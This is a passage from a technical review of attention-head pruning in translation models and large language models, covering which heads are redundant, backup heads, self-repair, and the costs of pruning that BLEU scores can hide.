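The model with seven fixed heads did slightly better than the fully learned one when both had six decoder layers, and slightly worse when both had one. Masking the remaining learned head lowered accuracy in every case, by up to 3.2 points, and Raganato and colleagues infer that this head specialises in word meaning. However, they masked it without retraining, which can itself lower accuracy. Running the same test on the model trained with eight fixed heads would show whether the encoder needs a learned head to tell word senses apart, but they did not do this.

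## Do multilingual models and language models that translate have as many spare heads?

A multilingual translation model seems to have about as many spare heads as a model for a single language pair. In a 2021 experiment, one multilingual model could lose about 30% of its encoder self-attention heads, or about 30% of its decoder-encoder heads, without retraining and with little drop in BLEU. How many heads can be removed from the large language models that now do much of machine translation is unknown. Recent studies find that a few per cent of these models' heads matter most for translation, but the studies mostly disable those heads, which doesn't show how many of the others a model can spare.

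### One model, five source languages

A multilingual model translates several languages with the same weights, but some of its heads might serve only one language and be spare when the model translates another. In *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021) looked for such heads in a public model that translates French, German, Italian, Spanish and Korean into English.

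The model is a variant of Transformer-big with six encoder layers, three decoder layers and 16 heads per attention sub-layer, which gives it 96 encoder self-attention heads and 48 decoder-encoder heads. The team masked heads of each kind separately and did not prune decoder self-attention. The test set was 2,137 sentences from TED talks, each available in all five languages with the same English reference, so BLEU scores are comparable across languages.

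The most thorough of their ranking methods, sequential backward selection, masks each remaining head in turn and translates a development set each time. It then permanently masks the head whose absence lowers BLEU least and repeats the process with the rest. For the 96 encoder heads, this takes 96 + 95 + … + 1 = 4,656 translations of the development set. If two heads do the same job, the method can remove one, after which removing the other lowers BLEU.

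This method gave the best results, as one would expect. Among the rankings that need less computation, confidence worked best for encoder self-attention, while a measure called coverage worked better for decoder-encoder attention. Coverage adds up the attention each source token receives, then sums the squares of those totals. The formula gives the highest scores to heads whose attention is concentrated on a few tokens, although the team describes it as measuring whether a head attends to the whole sentence. If four target tokens spread their attention evenly over four source tokens, the score is 4, and if they all attend only to the same source token, it is 16.

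Kim, Besacier and colleagues report BLEU as smoothed curves, without a table of scores. Their multilingual model could lose about 30% of its encoder heads (29) or about 30% of its decoder-encoder heads (14) before BLEU fell much. They do not report the loss from removing both sets together. Michel and colleagues' English–French model could lose about 20% of all its heads at once, so the two results are compatible. Kim's team notes that retraining might allow heavier pruning of the multilingual model, but they did not try it.

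Most of the important heads were the same for all five languages. Choosing heads separately for each language pair gave no significantly better BLEU than choosing them once for all five. The significance test was weak, though, because it pooled the scores from every level of pruning, which ranged from nearly full quality to unusable translations. It could easily miss a difference of one BLEU point at a single level.

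The importance of a few heads did depend on the language. Masking one decoder-encoder head lowered BLEU by up to 0.5 points for the four European languages but raised it by 0.03 for Korean. An encoder head in the first layer was very important for Korean but unimportant for Spanish.

### Heads that help one language and harm another

Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, removed heads to improve a multilingual model, not to shrink it. The model, XLM-R Base, has 144 heads and no decoder, so it can't translate and has no BLEU score. They trained it on English examples of two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another (XNLI) and labeling each word's part of speech. They then measured its accuracy in other languages.

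They ranked heads by their Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide the result of a joint effort among the participants. Suppose heads join the model one at a time in random order. A head's Shapley value is the average change in accuracy when it joins:

$$\varphi_h=\mathbb{E}_A\left[V(A\cup\{h\})-V(A)\right]$$

Here $A$ is the set of heads already in place and $V(A)$ is the model's accuracy with only those heads, minus its accuracy with none. If two heads do the same job and either one alone adds 3 points, the first to join adds 3 and the second adds nothing. Each comes first half the time, so each has a value of 1.5, even though masking either one alone would not change accuracy. A head with a negative value lowers accuracy on average, which Michel and colleagues' gradient score can't show because it ignores the sign of a head's effect.

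Calculating exact values would require testing every possible set of heads, so Held and Yang removed heads in randomly sampled orders. They stopped each run once fewer than half the heads remained, which gives more weight to a head's effect in a mostly complete model. Even with these shortcuts, the method took about 100 times as much computation as the gradient score.

They then removed every head whose value was reliably negative, without retraining. The table compares this with removing the same number of heads by gradient score or at random:

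| Task and language | Heads removed, of 144 | Full model, % | Random, % | Gradient score, % | Shapley values, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XNLI, English | 4 | 84.1 | 81.5 | 84.3 | 85.1 |
| XNLI, Swahili | 5 | 63.4 | 63.5 | 63.1 | 63.8 |
| XNLI, Chinese | 9 | 73.5 | 70.8 | 77.2 | 77.2 |
| Parts of speech, Arabic | 4 | 75.1 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 76.6 |
| Parts of speech, Chinese | 18 | 50.2 | 55.3 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

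Removing the selected heads raised XNLI accuracy by an average of 1.6 points over 15 languages. The largest gain was 12.4 points, on Chinese part-of-speech tagging, but removing 18 random heads also raised accuracy there by 5.1 points, so choosing the right heads explains only part of the gain. For seven of the 13 languages in the tagging task, the method found no harmful heads.

One head in the sixth layer helped with Swahili and harmed the other 14 languages on XNLI. The heads ranked in much the same order for those other languages, which agrees with the translation results. Removing harmful heads may help a translation model less, since the one that Kim, Besacier and colleagues found for Korean lowered BLEU by only 0.03 points.

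### One kind of attention instead of three

Most large language models have only a decoder. To translate, such a model receives a prompt such as "English: The cat sleeps. French:" and continues it with "Le chat dort". The source sentence and the translation form one sequence, and every token passes through the same layers and self-attention heads.

A single head can therefore do work that the older models divided among three kinds of head. When the model processes "sleeps", the head may attend to "cat", as an encoder self-attention head would. After the model has written "Le chat", the same head may attend to "chat", as in decoder self-attention, or to "sleeps", as in decoder-encoder attention. Source tokens can't attend to later tokens, however, so "cat" can't draw on "sleeps" as it could in an encoder.

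No figure comparable to "38 of 48 encoder heads" exists for these models. Researchers can only investigate which heads matter for translation, usually by comparing two prompts.

### Which heads matter for translation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, tested single-word translation in Llama-2-7B, which has 1,024 heads. They used two prompts. The first was a request for the Chinese word for "cloud", and the second had the same form but with "Nothing" in place of the target language's name. The team ran the model on the first prompt, replaced one head's output with its output from the second, and measured how much the score of the correct word changed.

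Fewer than 5% of the heads changed that score by more than 1%. Some of these heads attended to the source word, some to markers such as the language name, and some to neighbouring tokens. Language pairs with the same source or target language had more than 60% of their important heads in common.

To check the result, the team replaced the outputs of more and more heads with averages from the "Nothing" prompts. Accuracy on English–Chinese words fell sharply when they replaced the most important heads first, but stayed within 2% when they chose heads at random. They did not measure how disabling heads affected BLEU or COMET, a score from a neural network trained to predict human ratings of translations.

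Training only 64 selected heads raised Chinese–English BLEU from 15.6 to 21.3 and COMET from 73.1 to 79.1, slightly more than training the whole model, which gave 20.4 and 78.7. This shows that training a few heads is enough to improve translation when the rest of the model stays in place, but not that the model could translate without the rest.

The 5% figure also leaves out some useful heads by design. The team held all other heads fixed when they changed one, so they measured only the part of that head's effect that doesn't pass through other heads. A head in an early layer that supplies information to a later head would look unimportant, which may be why they found no important heads in the early layers.

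In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) studied sentences rather than words. To separate choosing the target language from preserving the meaning, they gave models five example translations and spoiled the examples in one of two ways. Mixing the target languages removed the information about which language to write. Replacing the translations with unrelated sentences in the right language removed the information that the meaning should stay the same. They then restored one head's normal output to see whether that head carried the missing information. Each test picked out fewer than 1% of heads, and these were largely the same across 20 translation directions. The two tests picked out mostly different heads, which the team calls language heads and translation heads.

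The team then set heads to zero in Gemma-3-12B and scored full translations. Removing as few as 1% of heads substantially lowered BLEU, far more than removing random heads did. When the model translated from English, losing language heads did the most damage, because it could no longer keep to the target language and mixed several in one sentence. When it translated into English, it still wrote English, and losing translation heads did the most damage. A heatmap shows the scores averaged over ten directions each way, not for single language pairs.

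In another test, the model received a sentence with no instruction or examples. Adding the average outputs of about 1% of the heads from each group made it translate about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. Those averages come from other sentences and are the same for every input, so in this test, at least, the selected heads supplied the task and the target language but not the meaning of the sentence, which had to come from the rest of the model.

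The choice of test also affects which heads look important. Lasnier and colleagues applied their method to Llama-2-7B and found that four of Zhang and colleagues' top five heads were language heads, which makes sense because the "Nothing" prompts remove the name of the target language. But the head Zhang and colleagues ranked first had almost no effect in the new test.

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) come closest to the older masking experiments. They replaced the outputs of the ten most important heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B with their averages, and BLEU fell in all eight target languages. Doing the same to ten random heads from the same layers lowered BLEU by about half as much, even though ten heads are only 1% of Llama's 1,024. At least in those layers, heads outside the top ten were not all spare.

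The same ten heads also mattered for multiple-choice questions in a single language. A translation model only translates, so a head that doesn't affect BLEU is probably safe to remove, but in a language model that head may be needed for another task. For example, after Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro pruned a language model, its prediction error stayed low, but it could no longer reproduce most of the passages it had memorised.

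None of these translation studies removed every head outside the important group. Recent work that prunes larger shares of heads often tests other tasks, such as text classification in *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers*. A direct test would learn a gate for every head on the translation task, as Voita and colleagues did, and report BLEU for each number of heads kept.

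### When attention doesn't predict effect

Ranking heads by what they attend to can mislead, though it would take less computation than testing each one. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied words whose translation depends on an earlier sentence. In "The lamp is broken. It is old", the German for "it" must be "sie", because "Lampe" is feminine.

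The study covers four language models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, translating from English into German, French, Polish and Russian. Besides gender, it tests formality, word endings and missing verbs that the translation has to supply. The tests cover 50 phenomena, each a combination of model, language and type of problem.

The team changed where a head attended rather than removing it, putting 99% of its attention on a chosen word, such as the earlier noun, and sharing the remaining 1% among the other tokens in their usual proportions. They then checked whether this made the model more often assign a higher probability to the correct translation than to versions with one wrong word. Testing every combination would have taken thousands of runs per model, so they used gradients to select the most promising 3% of combinations in most cases.

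Forcing some heads to attend to a relevant word raised accuracy, and several of these heads helped with more than one type of problem. But many heads that already attended strongly to a relevant word had no such effect. The team varied the attention that two of these heads in EuroLLM 1.7B gave the relevant word from 1% to 99%, and accuracy did not change significantly. They suggest that other heads in the model do the same job, and name one that attends to almost the same place.

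This is weaker evidence of redundancy than a removal test would give. A head whose attention is forced down to 1% still adds an output based on other words, and that output may be useful. Two heads are also too few to estimate how common such redundancy is.

Maka and colleagues measured BLEU and COMET only after training single heads to attend more to a chosen word. Accuracy on German pronouns rose by 1.0 to 2.7 percentage points from 83.1%. BLEU fell from 21.41 to between 20.90 and 21.39, and COMET, here on a scale of 0 to 1, went from 0.7862 to between 0.7857 and 0.7862. Neither score rose with pronoun accuracy, so they might not drop noticeably if a model lost a head that it needs for pronouns.

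### Sharing keys and values instead of deleting heads

Many newer models reduce the cost of attention without reducing the number of heads. In Shazeer's multi-query attention, all the heads of a sub-layer share one set of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{head}_i=\mathrm{Attention}(QW_i^Q,\;KW^K,\;VW^V)$$

The matrices $W^K$ and $W^V$ have no index $i$ because all heads share them. The heads can still attend to different tokens, since their queries differ, but they all get the same kind of information from a given token. With eight heads, the model stores an eighth as many keys and values for earlier tokens. It also needs 18 matrices per sub-layer instead of 32: eight for queries, eight for outputs, one for keys and one for values.

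Shazeer used this design in all three kinds of attention in an English–German model. These are the BLEU scores on the 2014 test set for models with the same total number of weights. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, while beam search keeps the four best partial translations.

| Attention | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| 8 heads with their own keys and values | 27.7 | 28.4 |
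| 8 heads with shared keys and values | 27.5 | 28.5 |
| 2 half-size heads with their own keys and values | 26.8 | 27.9 |

The last two models store the same amount for each token, because two sets of 64 numbers take as much room as one set of 128. The model with eight heads that share keys and values scored 0.6 to 0.7 BLEU points higher than the one with two heads that don't. Separate keys and values for every head were therefore largely redundant in this model, even though cutting the number and size of the heads lowered BLEU. All three models were trained from scratch, so the scores don't show what would happen if the heads of an already trained model had to share keys and values.

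Grouped-query attention lies between the two designs. It divides the heads into groups, and each group shares one set of keys and values:

$$\mathrm{head}_i=\mathrm{Attention}(QW_i^Q,\;KW_{g(i)}^K,\;VW_{g(i)}^V)$$

Here $g(i)$ is the group that head $i$ belongs to. With one group, this is multi-query attention, and with one head per group, it is ordinary multi-head attention. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 uses this design, with 32 heads per layer in eight groups of four.

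In the 2019 experiments, removing a head also removed its query, key, value and output matrices. Removing one head in Llama 3 deletes only its query and output matrices, because the other three heads in the group still need the keys and values. Pruning 25% of a layer's heads, or eight of 32, can therefore save different amounts of storage. The layer still stores all its keys and values if pruning removes one head from each group, but a quarter less if it removes two whole groups.

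## What do the results show about redundancy?

The head-pruning experiments show that a translation model can learn to work with far fewer heads, but not that the removed heads had no effect.

"Most heads are redundant" can mean several things. The heads may be idle, or they may duplicate other heads. They may have helped during training and have no use afterwards. Or they may do useful work that other parts of the model can learn to take over. Each meaning predicts a different set of results:

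| Meaning of "redundant" | Mask one head | Mask many heads together | Prune and retrain | Train the small layout from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | No loss | No loss | No loss | No loss |
| Duplicate | No loss | Large loss once every copy is gone | Little loss | Little loss |
| Useful only in training | No loss | No loss | No loss | Some loss |
| Replaceable | Some loss | Large loss | Little loss | Depends on how hard the small model is to train |
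| Observed in translation models | Mostly 0.15 points or less | About 10 points at 60% | A few tenths at 60% | 0.2 to 0.5 points below the pruned model |

No single meaning fits all the results, and a model can contain heads of every kind.

### Are the spare heads idle?

BLEU fell sharply once Michel and colleagues had masked more than a fifth of the heads, which would not have happened if most heads were idle. Li and colleagues used a learned ranking to choose which heads to remove from a smaller model, but removing just 12 of 72 without retraining still lowered BLEU by 2.3 points. Retrained models lost far more heads with almost no drop in BLEU, so many of those heads must have been contributing before pruning.

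The share of idle heads could be higher than a fifth. If the heads are ranked poorly, pruning removes useful ones and leaves idle ones in place. Replacing a head's output with zeros can also lower BLEU even if the head carried no information.

Some heads in recent language models come close to being idle. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, studied heads that attend mostly to the start token, a marker placed before the text. Attention weights must add up to 1, so a head that finds nothing useful in a text still has to put its weight somewhere. The start token is the same in every text, so a head that attends only to it adds nearly the same vector each time. To find such heads, the team measured the average weight that the start token receives:

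$$S_h=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\alpha_{t,0}^{(h)}$$

Here $T$ is the number of tokens in the text, and $\alpha_{t,0}^{(h)}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives the start token when it processes token $t$. A score of 0.9 means that 90% of the head's attention goes to the start token.

The team masked heads one at a time in three language models and tested each model on multiple-choice exam questions. Masking high-scoring heads, most of which were in the later layers, barely changed accuracy. The team then removed the highest-scoring heads together, without retraining. At a pruning ratio of 12.5%, Gemma-3-4B's average accuracy on eight tests fell only from 64.8% to 64.1%.

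How redundant Llama-3.1-8B appears depends heavily on the test. At a pruning ratio of 25%, its average accuracy fell from 67.3% to 63.1%, but its perplexity rose from 7.71 to 20.55. Another pruning method resulted in a lower perplexity of 10.75 but reduced accuracy to 57.2%.

Sok and colleagues did not test translation. If translation models also have heads that put 95% of their weight on one token, Behnke and Heafield's confidence ranking would protect those heads from pruning, since their confidence would be at least 0.95.

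Heads that seem idle on one kind of text can be active on another. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro removed 61% of the heads in GPT-2 XL, an older language model, without retraining it. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text improved, but the removed heads had been active on other text. In GPT-2 XL and two other language models, removing heads that looked unnecessary cut the number of memorised passages the model could recite by 44 to 94%.

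The choice of test also changed which heads looked unnecessary. In Pythia-2.8B, which has 1,024 heads, gates trained on Wikipedia text removed 396 heads, while gates trained on a last-word prediction test removed a different set of 249. Of 20,000 memorised passages, the model could still reproduce 4,726 with the Wikipedia-trained gates and 8,094 with the other gates.

Recitation magnifies small amounts of damage because a passage counts only if the model reproduces all of its next 16 tokens. If a pruned model got each token right 84% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete about 6% of passages, which is roughly the share that GPT-2 XL could still recite. Removing random heads also reduced recitation, while ruining the model's predictions, so the removed heads need not have specialised in memory.

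The damage fell mainly on memorised text, though. Before pruning, Pythia-2.8B's score for its preferred next token exceeded the runner-up's by 8.79 on memorised passages and by 2.01 on other text. After pruning with the Wikipedia gates, the gaps were 3.60 and 1.86. The removed heads had contributed to predictions that the Wikipedia test hardly measured.

### Do heads duplicate one another?

Duplicate heads would explain why masking one head usually doesn't lower BLEU, while masking many lowers it a lot. Michel and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but they don't show which heads perform the same function. Researchers have identified some heads that do in language models.

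Given a sentence such as "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should predict "Mary" as the next word. Earlier research had found three heads that copy the right name and eight that act as backups. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that disabling the three main heads changes the model's preference for the right name by only 0.28, from an initial 2.57. Disabling all 11 heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

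Gong and colleagues also prove that tests on an intact model can't always identify a backup head. If a backup has no effect while the main heads work, its output, gradient and masking effect can all match those of a head that never matters. Any ranking based on these measurements, including Michel and colleagues' gradient score, then gives both heads the same importance.

Their remedy is to measure each head's effect twice, with the main heads in place and with them removed. The score of head $u$ is the growth in its effect:

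$$\mathrm{comp}_u(S)=\mathcal{E}\left(z_S-z_{S\cup\{u\}}\right)-\mathcal{E}\left(z_\varnothing-z_{\{u\}}\right)$$

Here $S$ is the set of main heads, $z_M$ is the model's output scores when the heads in set $M$ are masked, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change. Suppose masking a head changes the output by 0.1 in the intact model and by 0.9 when the main heads are also masked. Its score is 0.8, which marks it as a likely backup. A head whose effect is 0.9 in both cases scores zero because, although it is important, it doesn't compensate for the loss of the main heads.

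This score ranked a known backup above another randomly chosen head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best ranking from the intact model alone. When the team removed other sets of three heads, causing similar damage, the figure fell to about 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of particular heads rather than to damage in general.

Larger groups of heads can also contribute to the same ability. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) examines induction heads, which help a language model continue a repeated sequence by finding the current token's earlier occurrence and attending to the token after it. Disabling the five clearest induction heads reduced this ability by 3.6% to 63.7%, depending on the model. In Pythia-2.8B, disabling a community of 443 heads reduced it by 97.1%, while disabling 443 heads from outside the community reduced it by 2.9%.

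These 443 heads seem to overlap in what they do, but each also adds something of its own. In another test, disabling 222 of them, together with heads from outside the community, destroyed 90.5% of the ability. If all 443 were interchangeable, the other 221 should have preserved much more of it.

Redundancy can vary between models that differ only in their random seed. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) studied ten small Transformers that sort sequences, disabling a group of components in each model individually and then together. Accuracy fell by an average of 3.1 percentage points when components were disabled individually and 43.8 when they were disabled together. In one model, disabling them individually slightly raised accuracy, while disabling them together lowered it from 73% to zero. In another, the losses were 9 and 14 points, which suggests little redundancy. Most head-pruning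 results for translation are each based on a single trained model, so their disagreements could partly reflect differences in random seed.

### Self-repair without spare heads

A small drop in BLEU after masking one head doesn't prove that another head duplicates it, because the rest of the model can compensate in other ways. Rushing and Nanda suggest that this self-repair may explain why Michel and colleagues could remove single heads with little effect on performance. *The Hydra Effect* reports that when a middle attention layer was removed from a 7-billion-parameter language model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score for the most likely next word.

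Rushing and Nanda estimate that the rescaling in layer normalisation could explain up to about 30% of the repair. Ahmad and colleagues put the share at no more than 4.5% in their experiments. The two studies disabled different components and used different tasks, so both figures may be right for their own settings.

Researchers also disagree about whether the "backups" are dormant in the intact model. Ahmad and colleagues tested this by weakening a signal in steps. A dormant component should stay at its resting level until the signal is weak enough, then jump. A component that already counteracts the signal in the intact model should do so steadily less as the signal weakens. The team fitted straight lines to the components' behaviour at three signal strengths and used them to predict behaviour at two strengths in between. The typical error was 9% of a component's range, which supports the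 second explanation.

They found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the name-copying task that Gong and colleagues used. Of the ten heads they could test, seven followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights. Gong and colleagues, however, describe the backups on this task as dormant until the main heads fail. A dormant backup is spare capacity, whereas a counterweight can't do the missing head's job and only makes that head look less important than it is.

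Some heads seem to get little help from either mechanism. Rushing and Nanda mention anecdotally that heads attending to the previous token don't seem to be repaired. Consistent with this, BLEU fell by about 3 points when Raganato and colleagues masked the previous-token pattern in all six encoder layers. But masking every layer left no copy of the pattern that could have compensated.

### Did the heads matter only during training?

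Extra heads seem to help training. Models trained from scratch with a pruned model's layout usually score a few tenths of a BLEU point lower than the pruned model itself, as Voita and colleagues found in all seven of their comparisons. But at least some of the extra heads are also useful after training, since masking more than about a fifth of the heads in a finished model lowers its score.

A weaker version of this idea fits better. A large set of heads may make it easier for training to find good weights, and the finished model then uses all the heads because nothing in training discouraged it. Voita and colleagues discouraged it by training gates on the heads and penalizing each open one.

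Training might also explain why models tolerate damage at all. No head goes missing in normal use, so backups seem to waste weights. Dropout may be one reason they form, since it left Wang and Tu's translation models with fewer important components. It can't be the only cause, because the model in *The Hydra Effect* was trained without it. *The Hydra Effect* conjectures that ordinary training updates occasionally break a component, which would favour models that can cope with the loss. Nobody has tested this conjecture on translation models.

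### Can other parts take over the work?

Training the remaining weights had the largest effect in the pruning experiments. When Li and colleagues removed two thirds of their model's heads, it lost 14.2 BLEU points if its other weights were frozen, but 0.8 if they were trained. The surviving heads and feed-forward networks had evidently learned to do new things or to work without the removed heads.

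Suppose a single head gives the decoder the information about whether the subject of a sentence is plural. Masking it causes errors in verb endings, and BLEU falls by 3 points. After retraining, another head carries this information, and BLEU recovers. The recovery shows that the model can translate equally well with one head fewer, while the drop before retraining shows that the original model used the head.

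Retraining also changes the surviving heads. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) distinguishes a head's importance when all other heads stay fixed from its importance when they can adapt. The two can differ widely. Masking all but one head in the last decoder-encoder layer ruins the translations, but a retrained model can translate adequately with one head there. If the other heads change a lot during retraining, the heads of the pruned model no longer correspond one to one with the original heads.

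### Does importance predict which heads can go?

Budhraja and colleagues tested this directly on their English–Russian translation model. Earlier studies had found that the most important heads sit in the lower layers of self-attention and the upper layers of decoder-encoder attention. The team removed heads in two ways, leaving more of them either in these layers or in the others. At 60%, for example, one version kept 5, 5, 5, 2, 1 and 1 heads in the six encoder layers, and the other kept 1, 1, 2, 5, 5 and 5. They chose the heads within each layer at random and then retrained the model. These are the changes in BLEU from 29.09:

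| Share of 144 heads removed | More heads left in the "important" layers | More heads left in the other layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.53 | +0.34 |
| 40% | +0.08 | +0.48 |
| 50% | −0.08 | +0.26 |
| 60% | −0.10 | −0.31 |
| 75% | −0.61 | −0.74 |

Protecting the important layers helped in three cases and hurt in two, and the differences were small. A layer's importance in the trained model was therefore a poor guide to how many of its lost heads retraining could compensate for.

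The test is limited because it used the importance of layers, not of individual heads, and left at least one head in every layer. A retrained model may depend heavily on one head in the last decoder-encoder layer and still work without the other seven.

The choice of heads seems to matter more when few are left. Budhraja and colleagues also varied how many heads of each kind the model kept. With 82% removed, the loss ranged from 1.26 to 2.14 BLEU points, a spread of 0.88, compared with about 0.2 between random choices. It is unclear which kind mattered most, because they took the counts from Voita and colleagues' models, and the counts for the two kinds of decoder head appear to be swapped.

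In BERT, removing half the heads at random before further training lowered average accuracy on four tasks by 0.9 percentage points, and removing 90% lowered it by 7. In 14 of 16 comparisons, removing all the heads from the middle layers did more harm than removing them from the same number of top and bottom layers.

Budhraja and colleagues also looked for which heads compensate for the pruned ones. After pruning BERT, they trained it on a sentence-comparison task and measured how much each remaining head's weights changed. The average change differed by less than 10% between any two layers, and heads near the pruned ones changed no more than distant ones. They conclude that all the remaining heads compensate about equally.

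The measurement does not fully support that conclusion. The same training seems to have taught BERT the task, so the weights would have changed even without pruning. The size of a change also doesn't show whether it compensates for pruning, and the team did not report changes in the feed-forward networks. A better test would subtract the changes in an unpruned model trained the same way. Nobody appears to have identified where a translation model compensates for pruning.

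### What might BLEU miss?

Some removed heads may handle cases that barely affect BLEU. Suppose a test set has 3,000 sentences and 60,000 words, and pruning makes the model get 50 more pronouns wrong. If the words around those pronouns match the reference as often as words elsewhere do, a model that scores about 29 would lose only about 0.1 BLEU points. A reader would notice the errors, but the loss would be negligible by the standards of most pruning studies. Maka and colleagues observed the reverse case, in which pronoun accuracy rose but BLEU did not.

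Michel and colleagues checked whether their results depended on the type of text. They masked each head of the English–French model in turn and measured BLEU on both newstest2013 and MTNT, a test set of noisy online text. The effects of masking on the two sets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects on one set tended to have similar effects on the other. The researchers suggest that the most important heads are "universally" important.

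The evidence is weaker for the heads that seem unimportant. A correlation of 0.5 means that the effects on one test set account for only a quarter of the variation on the other, and a few heads with large effects can produce much of that correlation. BLEU also varied more on the noisy text. The team masked only one head at a time in this comparison, so the results don't show whether the model can lose the same fifth of its heads on online comments as on news.

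The BERT results suggest that the share of heads a model can spare depends on the task. Without retraining after pruning, BERT could lose about 40% of its heads on a test of whether one sentence follows from another, 50% on tests of grammar and paraphrase detection, and 60% on a test of whether a film review is positive.

An average BLEU score can hide larger losses in some languages, as research on another kind of compression shows. In *What Do Compressed Multilingual Machine Translation Models Forget?*, Mohammadshahi, Nikoulina and colleagues (2022) removed individual weights, not heads, from M2M-100, a translation model with 12 billion parameters and 100 languages, and did not retrain it. With 30% of the weights removed, average BLEU across 3,763 language directions fell from 22.44 to 20.95. Languages with little training data lost much more than the average, especially as target languages.

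The team then used chrF, a score based on matching character sequences, to look at the sentences that changed most. In 1,521 cases, the pruned model's translation scored lower than the full model's by more than half the scale. The pruned model wrote 13.7% of these translations in the wrong language, compared with 5.9% for the full model. Others were unrelated to the source. For instance, a sentence about traffic flow became one about the earliest inhabitants of a place.

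Such failures were rare, given that each direction has about a thousand test sentences. Pruning also improved 863 translations by the same margin, often because the full model had produced unrelated text. Mohammadshahi and colleagues attribute these improvements to the pruned model losing errors memorised from noisy training data.

Gender errors increased more steadily. The team used English sentences in which a pronoun reveals a person's gender, such as a doctor referred to as "her", and checked the gender in the translation. They compared the model's accuracy scores for men, $f_m$, and women, $f_f$:

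$$\psi=\frac{f_m-f_f}{f_m+f_f}$$

This measure of bias is zero if the model does equally well on both. It rose from 17.4% to 21.7% with 30% of the weights removed and to 29.0% with 45% removed. Bias grew even for French and German, where BLEU hardly changed at 30%. A test of word senses was more reassuring, with an average bias of 72.4 both before and after removing 30% of the weights.

In their experiments, storing the weights at lower precision reduced average BLEU by just 0.13 points, about as much as Voita and colleagues' subtitle model lost with 81% of its heads removed. Yet 268 translations became drastically worse, and the word-sense bias rose from 72.4 to 74.0. A small drop in BLEU can therefore accompany real damage, although lower precision and head pruning may harm different abilities.

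There is little direct evidence on whether retraining a pruned model restores its handling of pronouns, negation and word senses as well as it restores BLEU. Michel, Voita, Li, Budhraja and their colleagues judged their pruned translation models by BLEU, not by human ratings, contrastive tests or COMET. Raganato and colleagues came close to testing this with ambiguous words, but masking the learned heads lowered BLEU as well as accuracy, and they did not retrain the models afterwards. Contrastive tests on a full model and a retrained pruned model with the same BLEU score would help to settle this.
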